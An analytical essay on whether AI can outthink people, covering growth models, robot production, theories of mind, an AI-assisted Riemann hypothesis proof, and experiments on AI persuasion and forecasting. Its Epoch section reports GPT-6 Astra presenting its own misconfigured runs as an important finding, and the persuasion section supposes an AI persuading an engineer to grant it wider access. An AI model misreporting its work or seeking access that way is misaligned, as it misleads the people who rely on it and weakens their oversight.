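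AI research is closer to mathematics than to medicine, because its experiments run on computers. As *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* explains, Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, takes a machine-learning project from the first idea to a draft paper entirely in software. Such research mainly has to wait for computing time. So the delays that protect people from sudden change in medicine or manufacturing might slow improvements in AI itself much less.

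### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University, writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He calls such slow tasks weak links. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), thinks weak links largely explain why economists forecast so much less growth than AI researchers do.

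Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if AI made some tasks infinitely productive and left all other tasks as they were. If the automated tasks account for a share s of the economy, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. When σ is zero, more of one task cannot make up for any shortfall in another. When σ is one or above, infinite output from a single task would make total output infinite. When σ is one half, the formula becomes 1/(1 − s), the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law.

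Jones and Tonetti set σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another, at 0.3. On that assumption, automating software infinitely well would raise American output by less than 1 per cent, because software makes up only about 2 per cent of the economy. If AI took over half of all paid labour, about a third of the economy, and did it infinitely well, output would rise by only 18 per cent. But the result is very sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.75, the same change would more than triple output.

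In the full model, AI gradually automates both production and research, and each new idea makes further automation easier. If machines keep improving at the pace seen across American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 per cent above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but the result shows how heavily the outcome depends on the last few tasks.

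These forecasts depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period. Their main estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

The history may also be a poor guide to AI that can do nearly everything. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), an investor's reply to Jones, argues that automation will come earlier than Jones allows, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

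Even if economic growth is slow, the dangers of AI could arrive quickly. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks forward, because breaking one link can disable the whole chain. He gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attacker would not need new factories or have to wait for the rest of the economy to catch up.

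### Machines that build machines

Unlike software, which can be copied in moments, robots have to be built in factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast factories and robots could multiply if AI could do all human mental work and control robots. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. The tables show, for instance, how much electricity and ore go into a given amount of aluminium. He then uses a method devised by John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it put all its output back into production.

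Binder finds that, with no new technology, a fully automated economy could double its physical output in about a year, or in well under two years once construction time is included. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it makes, and because extra factories would have no workers. Robots could do that work. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

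The first years would be slower, because the world has few capable robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand, so in Binder's model of the transition it takes about four years to double and another two to double again. The only resource he expects to run short is oil. He estimates that the economy would double in closer to two years than one if it replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants.

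Binder and the economists disagree about how much weak links limit output. Suppose people still have to do one task in 20. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, making the other 19 tasks infinitely productive raises output less than fourfold. Binder says output could grow 20-fold, because workers who lose their jobs in the other 19 tasks can move to the remaining one. The formula keeps the amount of work done on that task fixed. Binder's assumption is more realistic over many years if most people could learn the remaining task, but not if that task is something like brain surgery.

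*The Industrial Explosion* also concludes that robots and their factories could replicate themselves about once a year with current physical technology. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. The essay also describes an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers and output rises about tenfold, because workers become twice as productive, organisations run three times as well and twice as many people do manual work. These multipliers are rough guesses, but the stage matters for human control because AI could be running much of industry while people still did most of the physical work.

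The online introduction to Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, rightly objects that his analysis establishes that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. A growth rate calculated from 2017 purchases assumes that AI can run every mine, port and machine shop without people.

For the next few years, counting factories and parts is more informative. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if spending is unlimited, and at least two years in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Even if every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids,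 there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

Denain and Rivière, of the research group Epoch AI, then suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They look at how production responded to earlier emergencies, such as the American drive to build fighter planes in the Second World War, and conclude that factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030.

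Billions of people do physical work, so robots on that scale would replace very few of them. But the estimate assumes that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion, and it leaves out robots that build other robots. If output reached 10 million a year and then doubled every year, as Binder thinks possible under full automation, it would pass a billion a year within another seven years. The need to build factories could therefore delay a transformation by most of a decade without making it less complete.

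## Could AI think in ways that more human thinking could not match?

Slow experiments and scarce factories would delay any mind. Premise 3 is about the thinking itself. If AI differs from people only in speed and number, then enough people with enough time could work out anything an AI could. If AI can also reach what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, people might not understand what it was doing, however long they studied it.

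### The argument that all general minds are equivalent

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape according to a fixed table of rules. He modelled it on a clerk doing sums with pencil and paper. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other by reading a description of the other machine from its tape and following that machine's rules step by step. This is why a laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. A patient clerk could also run those programs, because the universal machine's own rules are simple enough for a person to follow.

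Deutsch builds on this result in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to explain anything that has an explanation, through guessing and then criticising their guesses. In his view a mind either has this ability or lacks it, and no mind can have a greater one, just as no computer can compute more than a universal one. An AI that could really think would be another universal explainer. It might think faster and remember more, but people could make up the difference with computers and notebooks. Deutsch regards the idea that some truths will always be beyond human understanding as a claim that the world cannot be explained, much like a belief in the supernatural.

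Turing's proof does not establish all of this, because someone can imitate a machine without understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers messages in it by following written rules. Likewise, a clerk who worked through every step of an AI's calculation would get the right answer but might not know why it was right. Deutsch's argument also depends on the claim that people can always find an explanation short enough to grasp. His main evidence is that science has explained things far from everyday experience, such as the insides of stars. That record is impressive, but it includes only the explanations that people have found.

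Logic provides a reason for doubt, since some short statements have only very long proofs. For example, in a consistent set of rules for arithmetic, one can write a sentence that means, in effect, "these rules give no proof of this sentence shorter than a trillion trillion symbols". The sentence is true and provable from the rules, but every proof is too long for anyone to read. Deutsch has a good reply, which is that a person can reason about the rules from outside and see in a few lines that the sentence must be true, because a short proof would contradict what it proved. It is disputed whether people can always find such a shortcut.

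### What equivalence is worth in practice

Even if Deutsch is right in principle, the time required may make his point useless. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Each one takes about two arithmetic steps per parameter (a number adjusted in training), so a model that uses 500 billion parameters takes about a trillion (10¹²) steps for each word or piece of a word.

A person doing one step per second without stopping would need about 32,000 years, or 400 lifetimes of 80 years, to produce a single word. An answer of 1,000 words would take 32 million years.

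Sharing the work among all eight billion people would still be slow. Each person would have only 125 steps per word, or about two minutes' work, but a large model processes each word in a long series of layers, and each layer depends on the results of the one before. People would have to exchange an enormous number of slips of paper after every layer, which would take far longer than the sums.

The calculation understates what people can do, because the 32,000 years rule out only copying the machine's method. People could still reach the same conclusion by a method of their own, if they have one. A person can write the next word of a sentence in under a second, for example, because the brain has its own way of doing so. The practical gap is therefore widest on problems where no human method works.

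A 1999 chess game offers some evidence of what extra human thinking can achieve. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move after hearing from four strong young advisers. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months.

Science may work in a similar way. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted the important advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames poor organisation, since scientists can absorb only a small part of what their colleagues produce. Another commenter, a physicist, thinks the easy discoveries have already been made. Many laboratories could do the first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, but a few years later a publishable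 result required stacking several of these delicate sheets and wiring them up without a flaw.

The two explanations have different consequences for AI. Better organisation could help a large team of AI systems that share what they learn, but harder problems would slow AI down too. Either way, adding people brings much less than a proportional gain, so even if enough human thinking could match an AI, it may take far more people than there are.

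### The step from chimpanzees to people

A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human brain. Both are made of the same kinds of cells in much the same arrangement, and the two lineages split only about six or seven million years ago. Yet no number of chimpanzees could build a telescope, however much time they had.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky compares human and ape brains to argue that improvements in thinking do not quickly become harder to achieve or less useful. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce an ape's brain, but only a few million more, and no fundamentally new design, to produce a human one. If each improvement had been much harder to achieve than the last, our ancestors' intelligence should have stalled not far above that of other apes.

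He also argues that an AI could use each improvement to find the next, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that every gain in ability leads to a further gain k times as large. An initial gain of 1 then grows to

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

which adds up to 1/(1 − k) if k is less than one. When k is 0.5, the total is twice the initial gain, and when k is 0.9 it is ten times. When k is one or more, the sum has no limit, and improvement continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips. Nobody has measured k for AI systems, and it need not stay constant. Naam, who argued that minds become much harder to design as they improve, in effect expects it to fall below one.

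One weakness of the comparison with chimpanzees is that a human who grew up alone would not build a telescope either. People with modern bodies have existed for about 300,000 years and spent most of that time without farming or writing. Much of the gap between the species therefore comes from knowledge that people passed on through language, and only part of it from what one brain can do.

Deutsch can accept all of this account. On his view, humans crossed the threshold to universal explanation and chimpanzees did not, so the step can happen only once. Yudkowsky's side can answer that a chimpanzee could not have foreseen human science, and that people are no better placed to rule out a further step. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it gives no reason to think a further step exists.

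According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom also makes a more modest comparison, between people who have a certain mental ability and people who lack it. Someone born unable to recognise faces can often identify a friend by hair, voice or walk, but more slowly and with more mistakes. An AI might similarly have an intuitive sense of 24-dimensional shapes, as people have of solid objects. Mathematicians cannot picture such shapes, but they have proved a good deal about them with algebra. People who lack such an ability would be at a lasting disadvantage, but they could still make some progress on the subject.

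This suggests that "difference in kind" covers a range of cases whose sizes are hard to estimate. *Superintelligence 5* points out that nobody knows what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten, whereas ten times the speed or ten times the workers is easy to understand.

### People using AI as the comparison

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the dispute over kinds of mind by comparing AI with "people acting with the help of AI". They see no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two. They call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent and doubt that anyone could rank different species on a single scale of intelligence. They think human intelligence is special because people use tools and can absorb other intelligences into their own.

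Narayanan and Kapoor concede that chess is an exception. A human teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever the program recommends. They attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas because few tasks need fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. They expect AI to far outperform people in relatively few real-world tasks, and predict that it will not do so in forecasting or persuasion.

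The history of chess makes Narayanan and Kapoor's concession more worrying than they allow. In 2005 two American amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of humans and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. People still contributed then, because they knew when to distrust a program and which lines it should examine more deeply. The programs then improved until people had little left to add. A study of human-machine teams in 2005 would have supported Narayanan and Kapoor's general view but been a poor guide to the next fifteen years.

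Comparing AI with people who use AI is also logically flawed, because those people can always match the machine by accepting its answers. To find out whether the person matters, a researcher has to compare the team with the machine working alone. The difference is now close to zero in chess, but it is still large in many other jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that researchers learn little about such work by testing machines alone or people alone.

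In their comparison, they also assume that the AI is on the person's side. People using AI could check or oppose a misaligned system only if they had another system of similar ability that they could trust.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive AI-assisted discovery of 2026 bears on all three positions. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A smooth formula estimates how many primes lie below any number, and the hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of that number. For primes below a trillion, for example, the estimate should be off by roughly a million at most.

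On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. By his account, he noticed that two very different ideas, one of them new, combined in a simplified setting to give an easy proof of a related theorem. He then picked out the part of the full problem where the same combination might work, and Claude took over from there. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

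Alpöge gives an example that he expects will astonish other mathematicians. The proof relies on theta lifts, operations that carry a function with certain symmetries into a new setting. Claude suggested applying a chain of lifts as long as the square root of the number of terms in the sum under study, so a sum of a million terms would take a thousand lifts in a row. Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of some of this mathematics and that he announced the proof before he fully understood it.

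The plan derives from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a simpler, related problem. Anthropic reports that when Claude was asked earlier to settle the hypothesis, it failed and produced only a partial result as a by-product. Claude recommended having a human number theorist check that work, according to Anthropic.

This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude, but it includes several details that do not flatter him. If it is accurate, humans contributed much at the start and little at the end. The plan drew on human ideas, so a purely human team might have followed it to the same proof. Mathematicians had tried for 167 years without finding one, which shows that it was hard for people to find but does not settle whether they ever would have.

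#### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct. Dozens of people had compiled it, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which confirmed that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

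Mathematicians therefore knew the hypothesis was true before any of them could explain why. McBurnett quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The proof's 17 million lines are a poor measure of how far it lies beyond human understanding, because much of that length was unnecessary. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge, after deciding he could not produce anything readable, made the proof long partly as a joke and bet that most of it was superfluous. He was also joking when he said that a written version filled 250,000 pages. The true figure was 60,000.

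Jay (2026) says in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the proof. The rest builds the tools that the argument needs, including many established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by automatically deleting whatever the final theorems did not use. They could remove only about 8 per cent, and their version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite in about 76,000 lines. According to Rubinstein, it proves the same five theorems and passed all the same kinds of checks. An ordinary computer can build it in an hour or two, while the original needed 21 hours on a powerful one.

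The rewrite is more than 200 times shorter, and it took five days. Jay estimates that it equals fewer than 1,300 pages of readable mathematics, but he bases this on the joke figure of 250,000 pages. The same method gives about 300 pages with the true figure, although the rewrite probably contains more per line. A specialist willing to spend a year or two could work through an argument of either length.

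So the shortening is evidence against the idea that the proof is too big for a human mind. It is weaker evidence that people can understand the proof, because shorter code is not always easier to follow. Sernau's team also produced a readable edition, which runs to 300,000 lines. People did not do the shortening by themselves, either.

Explanations for human readers were still incomplete at the end of November. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from a central inequality. It reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses but proves none of them outright. McBurnett also describes a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University that lists the steps it assumes.

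The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, calls AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed", since it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. If that is the main obstacle, the problem is poor explanation and may be temporary. Ten days is too short to judge, since human mathematicians have often needed years to absorb one another's long proofs.

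People using AI did well at a related task in the same week. Alessandro Masullo had released a rival 940-page proof, written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. No journal could have refereed the manuscript that quickly. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, the tools extended what people could do, though it is less clear how much the ninety people added to what their agents did.

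### Where the same models fall short of people

If these systems were simply very fast mathematicians, they should find ordinary office research easy. Epoch AI tested this on its own work. In the first full round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other's work.

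Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, where 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The models did better at well-defined work such as coding than at work that calls for judgement. For example, they proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

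GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A competent junior researcher would probably have checked the settings first.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six newer models in November, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, and that none met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

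These results are evidence against the view that AI has already surpassed human thinking in general, but they are weaker evidence about what future AI will be able to do. Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, whose staff may favour work that resembles their own. The models are also improving. When an Epoch researcher first tried to automate his job in February, AI failed every task. By October, Hong and colleagues had dropped a simple charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt.

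The finding that models reuse existing ideas does not rule out a new kind of thinking, because a new combination of old ideas can produce a result nobody had reached. The Riemann proof began from existing ideas, as does most good human research. Claude combined ideas to reach a new result in number theory, where a mathematician chose the direction and a program could check every step. In Epoch's tasks, the models had no such program and had to judge the quality of their own work.

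Both the strengths and the weaknesses in this evidence fit premise 3 badly. A human researcher sped up a thousand times would not contribute so much to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and then mistake a faulty setting for a discovery. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls this unevenness "jagged". He considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but finds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Its weaknesses are also harder to describe than those of older models, because they are no longer simple errors.

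Current AI therefore already has different strengths and weaknesses from people, but this difference is much less than quality superintelligence.

### Telling a difference in kind from a difference in degree

Deutsch and Bostrom predict different results when people try to learn from an AI that outperforms them. If Deutsch is right that the difference is one of degree, more time, more people and better teaching should keep bringing human performance closer to the AI's. If Bostrom is right that it is one of kind, human performance should stop improving well below the AI's, just as more training would not teach a dog to understand contracts.

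An experiment could test this in three stages. First, experts attempt a type of problem that the AI solves reliably. Next, they study the AI's solutions and explanations for as long as they find useful. Finally, they attempt new problems of the same type with the AI switched off, so that they can't score perfectly by copying its answers.

Something close to this has happened in chess. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, for ideas absent from human play. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas, along with the program's moves. All four did better afterwards on new positions of the same kind. So people could learn at least some of the ideas that were new to them, which favours Deutsch's view. The grandmasters still could not have beaten AlphaZero, because understanding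 an idea did not mean they would find it during a game in every position where it applied.

A harder test over the next few years is whether mathematicians can use the Riemann proof's method to prove something new without AI. McBurnett reports that Axiom, an AI company, extended the method to a wider version of the hypothesis within ten days, taking three published theorems as given. Such extensions show how much people and AI can do together but leave unclear what people alone have learned.

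A single success would prove that people can master the idea, but a failure would be less conclusive, because a defender of universality could always say that the experts needed another decade or a better teacher. Researchers could make the test fairer by fixing the teaching time and methods in advance, and by measuring whether people were still improving at the end. If many experts stopped improving at the same point under different teachers, while the AI kept solving such problems easily, a difference in kind would become the better explanation. No one has published such a result for any current system.

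For human control, a large difference of degree could be just as serious as a difference in kind. Suppose an AI designs a power grid, and engineers would need ten years to understand why the design is safe, but the government has to decide within a month whether to use it. The engineers may be universal explainers, as Deutsch believes, but the government must still either trust the AI or do without its design.

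## What happens when people and AI compete directly?

If people already do a task about as well as it can be done, AI may match them but can't do much better. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was true of forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and of persuading people to act against their own interests. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at either task. They expected teams of people with simple automated tools to be especially hard to beat. By the end of 2026, researchers had tested AI against skilled people at both tasks.

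### Errors that nobody can remove

Both predictions rely on irreducible error, the part of prediction error that remains because the outcome is partly random or unknowable in advance. One common measure of a forecast's accuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of the event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

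(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second remains even when p equals q, so greater intelligence cannot remove it. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and someone who says 60 per cent scores 0.22. Because the difference is so small, a contest needs a great many questions to show which of two good forecasters is better.

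The "true chance" also depends on what a forecaster could find out. Someone who follows the national polls might give a candidate a 60 per cent chance of winning, while someone who has also read every local newspaper might give the same candidate 90 per cent. Some error that looks irreducible may therefore come from evidence that nobody had time to read.

Persuasion has no equally neat formula, but it has a similar limit because some people hold their views too firmly for any argument to change them. Narayanan and Kapoor think skilled persuaders are already close to that limit. They concede that people have some minor weaknesses, such as limited patience when persuading and poor calibration when forecasting (events that people call 70 per cent likely do not happen 70 per cent of the time). They are not sure how large an advantage these weaknesses could give AI, so it is unclear how large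 a lead would prove them wrong.

### Eighteen thousand arguments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four preregistered experiments that compared AI with human persuaders. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Each participant was randomly assigned a human or AI persuader, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is the difference between the final ratings of participants who chatted with a persuader and those of the control group, after adjusting for their starting views.

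The AI side consisted of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to persuade by providing information. They faced several kinds of people:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
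| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The stronger groups had good reason to try hard, since the best performer in each won £1,000. The tournament players were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over three weeks. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions and did about eight hours of paid research before the first experiment.

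Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none matched the AI average of 13.9 points. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders.

### Slowing the AI down

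The researchers then tried to close the gap by inviting the debaters back and giving 43 of them a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person. They could also stop at any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

After coaching, the debaters made 54 per cent more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could have been chance. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 afterwards. The debaters could see what the AI was doing, as the chess grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero could, but they could not type fast enough to do it themselves.

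The other approach was to slow the AI down and shorten its messages. In the first experiment, debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to reply, while AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. So in the second experiment, some participants talked to an AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote messages about as long as the debaters'. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day to bring the overall average length close to the debaters'.

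When the AI was limited to human length and speed, its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 points ahead, so a small advantage for either side is still possible.

The number of factual claims explains much of this result. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and people. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed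 talking to it fell by only about half as much.

### Does this mean AI is the same but faster?

For persuasion, the experiment is good evidence for premise 3, the claim that AI differs from people only in speed and number. An AI with better arguments, or a better sense of what would persuade a particular person, should have kept some of its lead when it had to write like a debater, but any lead it kept was too small to detect.

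The debaters may even have been slightly better per word, since the slowed AI only tied with them despite writing more. It wrote roughly 350 words to their 280, because its conversations lasted 6.4 exchanges on average and theirs lasted 4.7.

However, the slowed AI kept an advantage in preparation, which a word limit cannot remove. By the second experiment, the debaters had spent about 16 paid hours researching ten positions of their own choosing. The AI needed no such preparation and could have switched to another subject immediately. This could also count as speed, because the AI had in effect already done its reading on almost every subject. The restriction may also have been unfair to the AI, because the debaters had practised writing short messages, while nobody had trained the models to persuade people in 50 words.

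The result supports the idea of "the same but faster", but it fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They thought human slowness would not matter in many areas, which seem to include casual conversation about politics, yet speed decided the contest. Limited patience, one of the minor weaknesses they conceded, may be hard to separate from slowness, since a persuader who writes faster needs less patience to make 37 points.

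The tie explains why AI wins, but people who argue against an AI outside the laboratory can't count on a tie, because nobody there makes the AI wait 92 seconds. Real campaigners could narrow the gap somewhat, because the experiment's software did not let anyone paste text or let human persuaders type while waiting for a reply. A campaign can give its volunteers paragraphs to paste.

On the other hand, the researchers compared single conversations, so the lead they measured doesn't include the AI's advantage in numbers. A person who argues for 14 minutes at a time can have about 34 conversations in an eight-hour day, while an AI can hold thousands at once.

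Within a single conversation, though, the limit is now how fast the reader can read. At an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, 294 words take over a minute to read, so an AI would gain nothing by writing even faster. Adding more claims should also help less and less. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. The measured relationship suggests that gaining another 4 would require tripling the number again, to more than 110 claims in a quarter of an hour, which few people could absorb.

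The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were inaccurate. The number of accurate claims also predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. An honest debater who stops to check a fact is therefore at a disadvantage against a fast opponent who doesn't.

Most of the effect had faded five to ten months after the conversations. In September 2026 the researchers asked the participants from the first three experiments for their views again, and 2,782 replied. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. A single conversation with an AI therefore does little lasting damage to people's independence of mind. Nobody has yet tested whether daily conversations over a year would have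 a larger lasting effect.

All of this evidence comes from strangers who exchanged text for pay. A friend, a doctor or a union organiser has a relationship with the listener, and might do much better against AI than the debaters did.

### Giving up a pound

The first three experiments do not test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, because participants gave up nothing by changing an answer on a questionnaire. The fourth came closer because it asked participants to give up money. It matched AI against 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

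The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. It persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave more.

The AI beat professionals at their own job, but the result is weak evidence about whether it can persuade people to act against their self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier test in which people gave up £20 to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. Here the sacrifice was only £1, and many donors are glad afterwards that they gave. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they donated.

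The prediction about self-interest is therefore still untested, and it will be difficult to test because no ethics committee would let researchers try to persuade people to hand over their savings. The best evidence may eventually come from comparing how much money human and AI fraudsters take from similar victims.

It is also unclear how much self-interest protects people. People who lose their savings to a fraud usually believed they were making a good investment. An engineer whom an AI persuades to grant it wider access would probably think this was sensible. In such cases the persuader only needs to change the person's beliefs about the facts, not overcome their self-interest, and the political experiments suggest that AI is good at changing beliefs. But the participants in those experiments had little reason to resist, and an engineer with time to check the claims and colleagues to consult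 would be harder to persuade.

### What a larger model adds

If persuasion depends on how many facts a system can deliver, greater intelligence should help only modestly. Earlier experiments also suggest this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Training the largest models took more than 10,000 times as much computing as training the smallest.

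On average, each tenfold increase in training compute made a model 1.59 points more persuasive. At that rate, a model would need more than 400 times as much compute to gain 4.2 points, the lead that unrestricted AI had over its slowed version. Among models that companies had already refined with their own methods, the researchers could not detect a reliable benefit from size.

Training and instructions mattered more than model size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a model small enough to run on a laptop matched a version of GPT-4o. Giving a model information about the listener,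 which many people fear AI will exploit, added less than half a point on average.

These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that persuasion has a ceiling not far above present performance. They also show that a group without a large computing budget could get close to it. But the experiments covered only models from May 2025 or earlier, and compared them by the computing used in initial training. Later models have improved in other ways, such as reasoning for longer before they answer. We also cannot tell from the estimate whether a much more capable system would find a method of persuasion that none of these models used.

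### AI against superforecasters

AI has not beaten people so clearly at forecasting. Superforecasters are people who have consistently outperformed others in prediction tournaments. By July 2026, the performance of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from theirs, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's continuing contest, which anyone can enter with an AI system.

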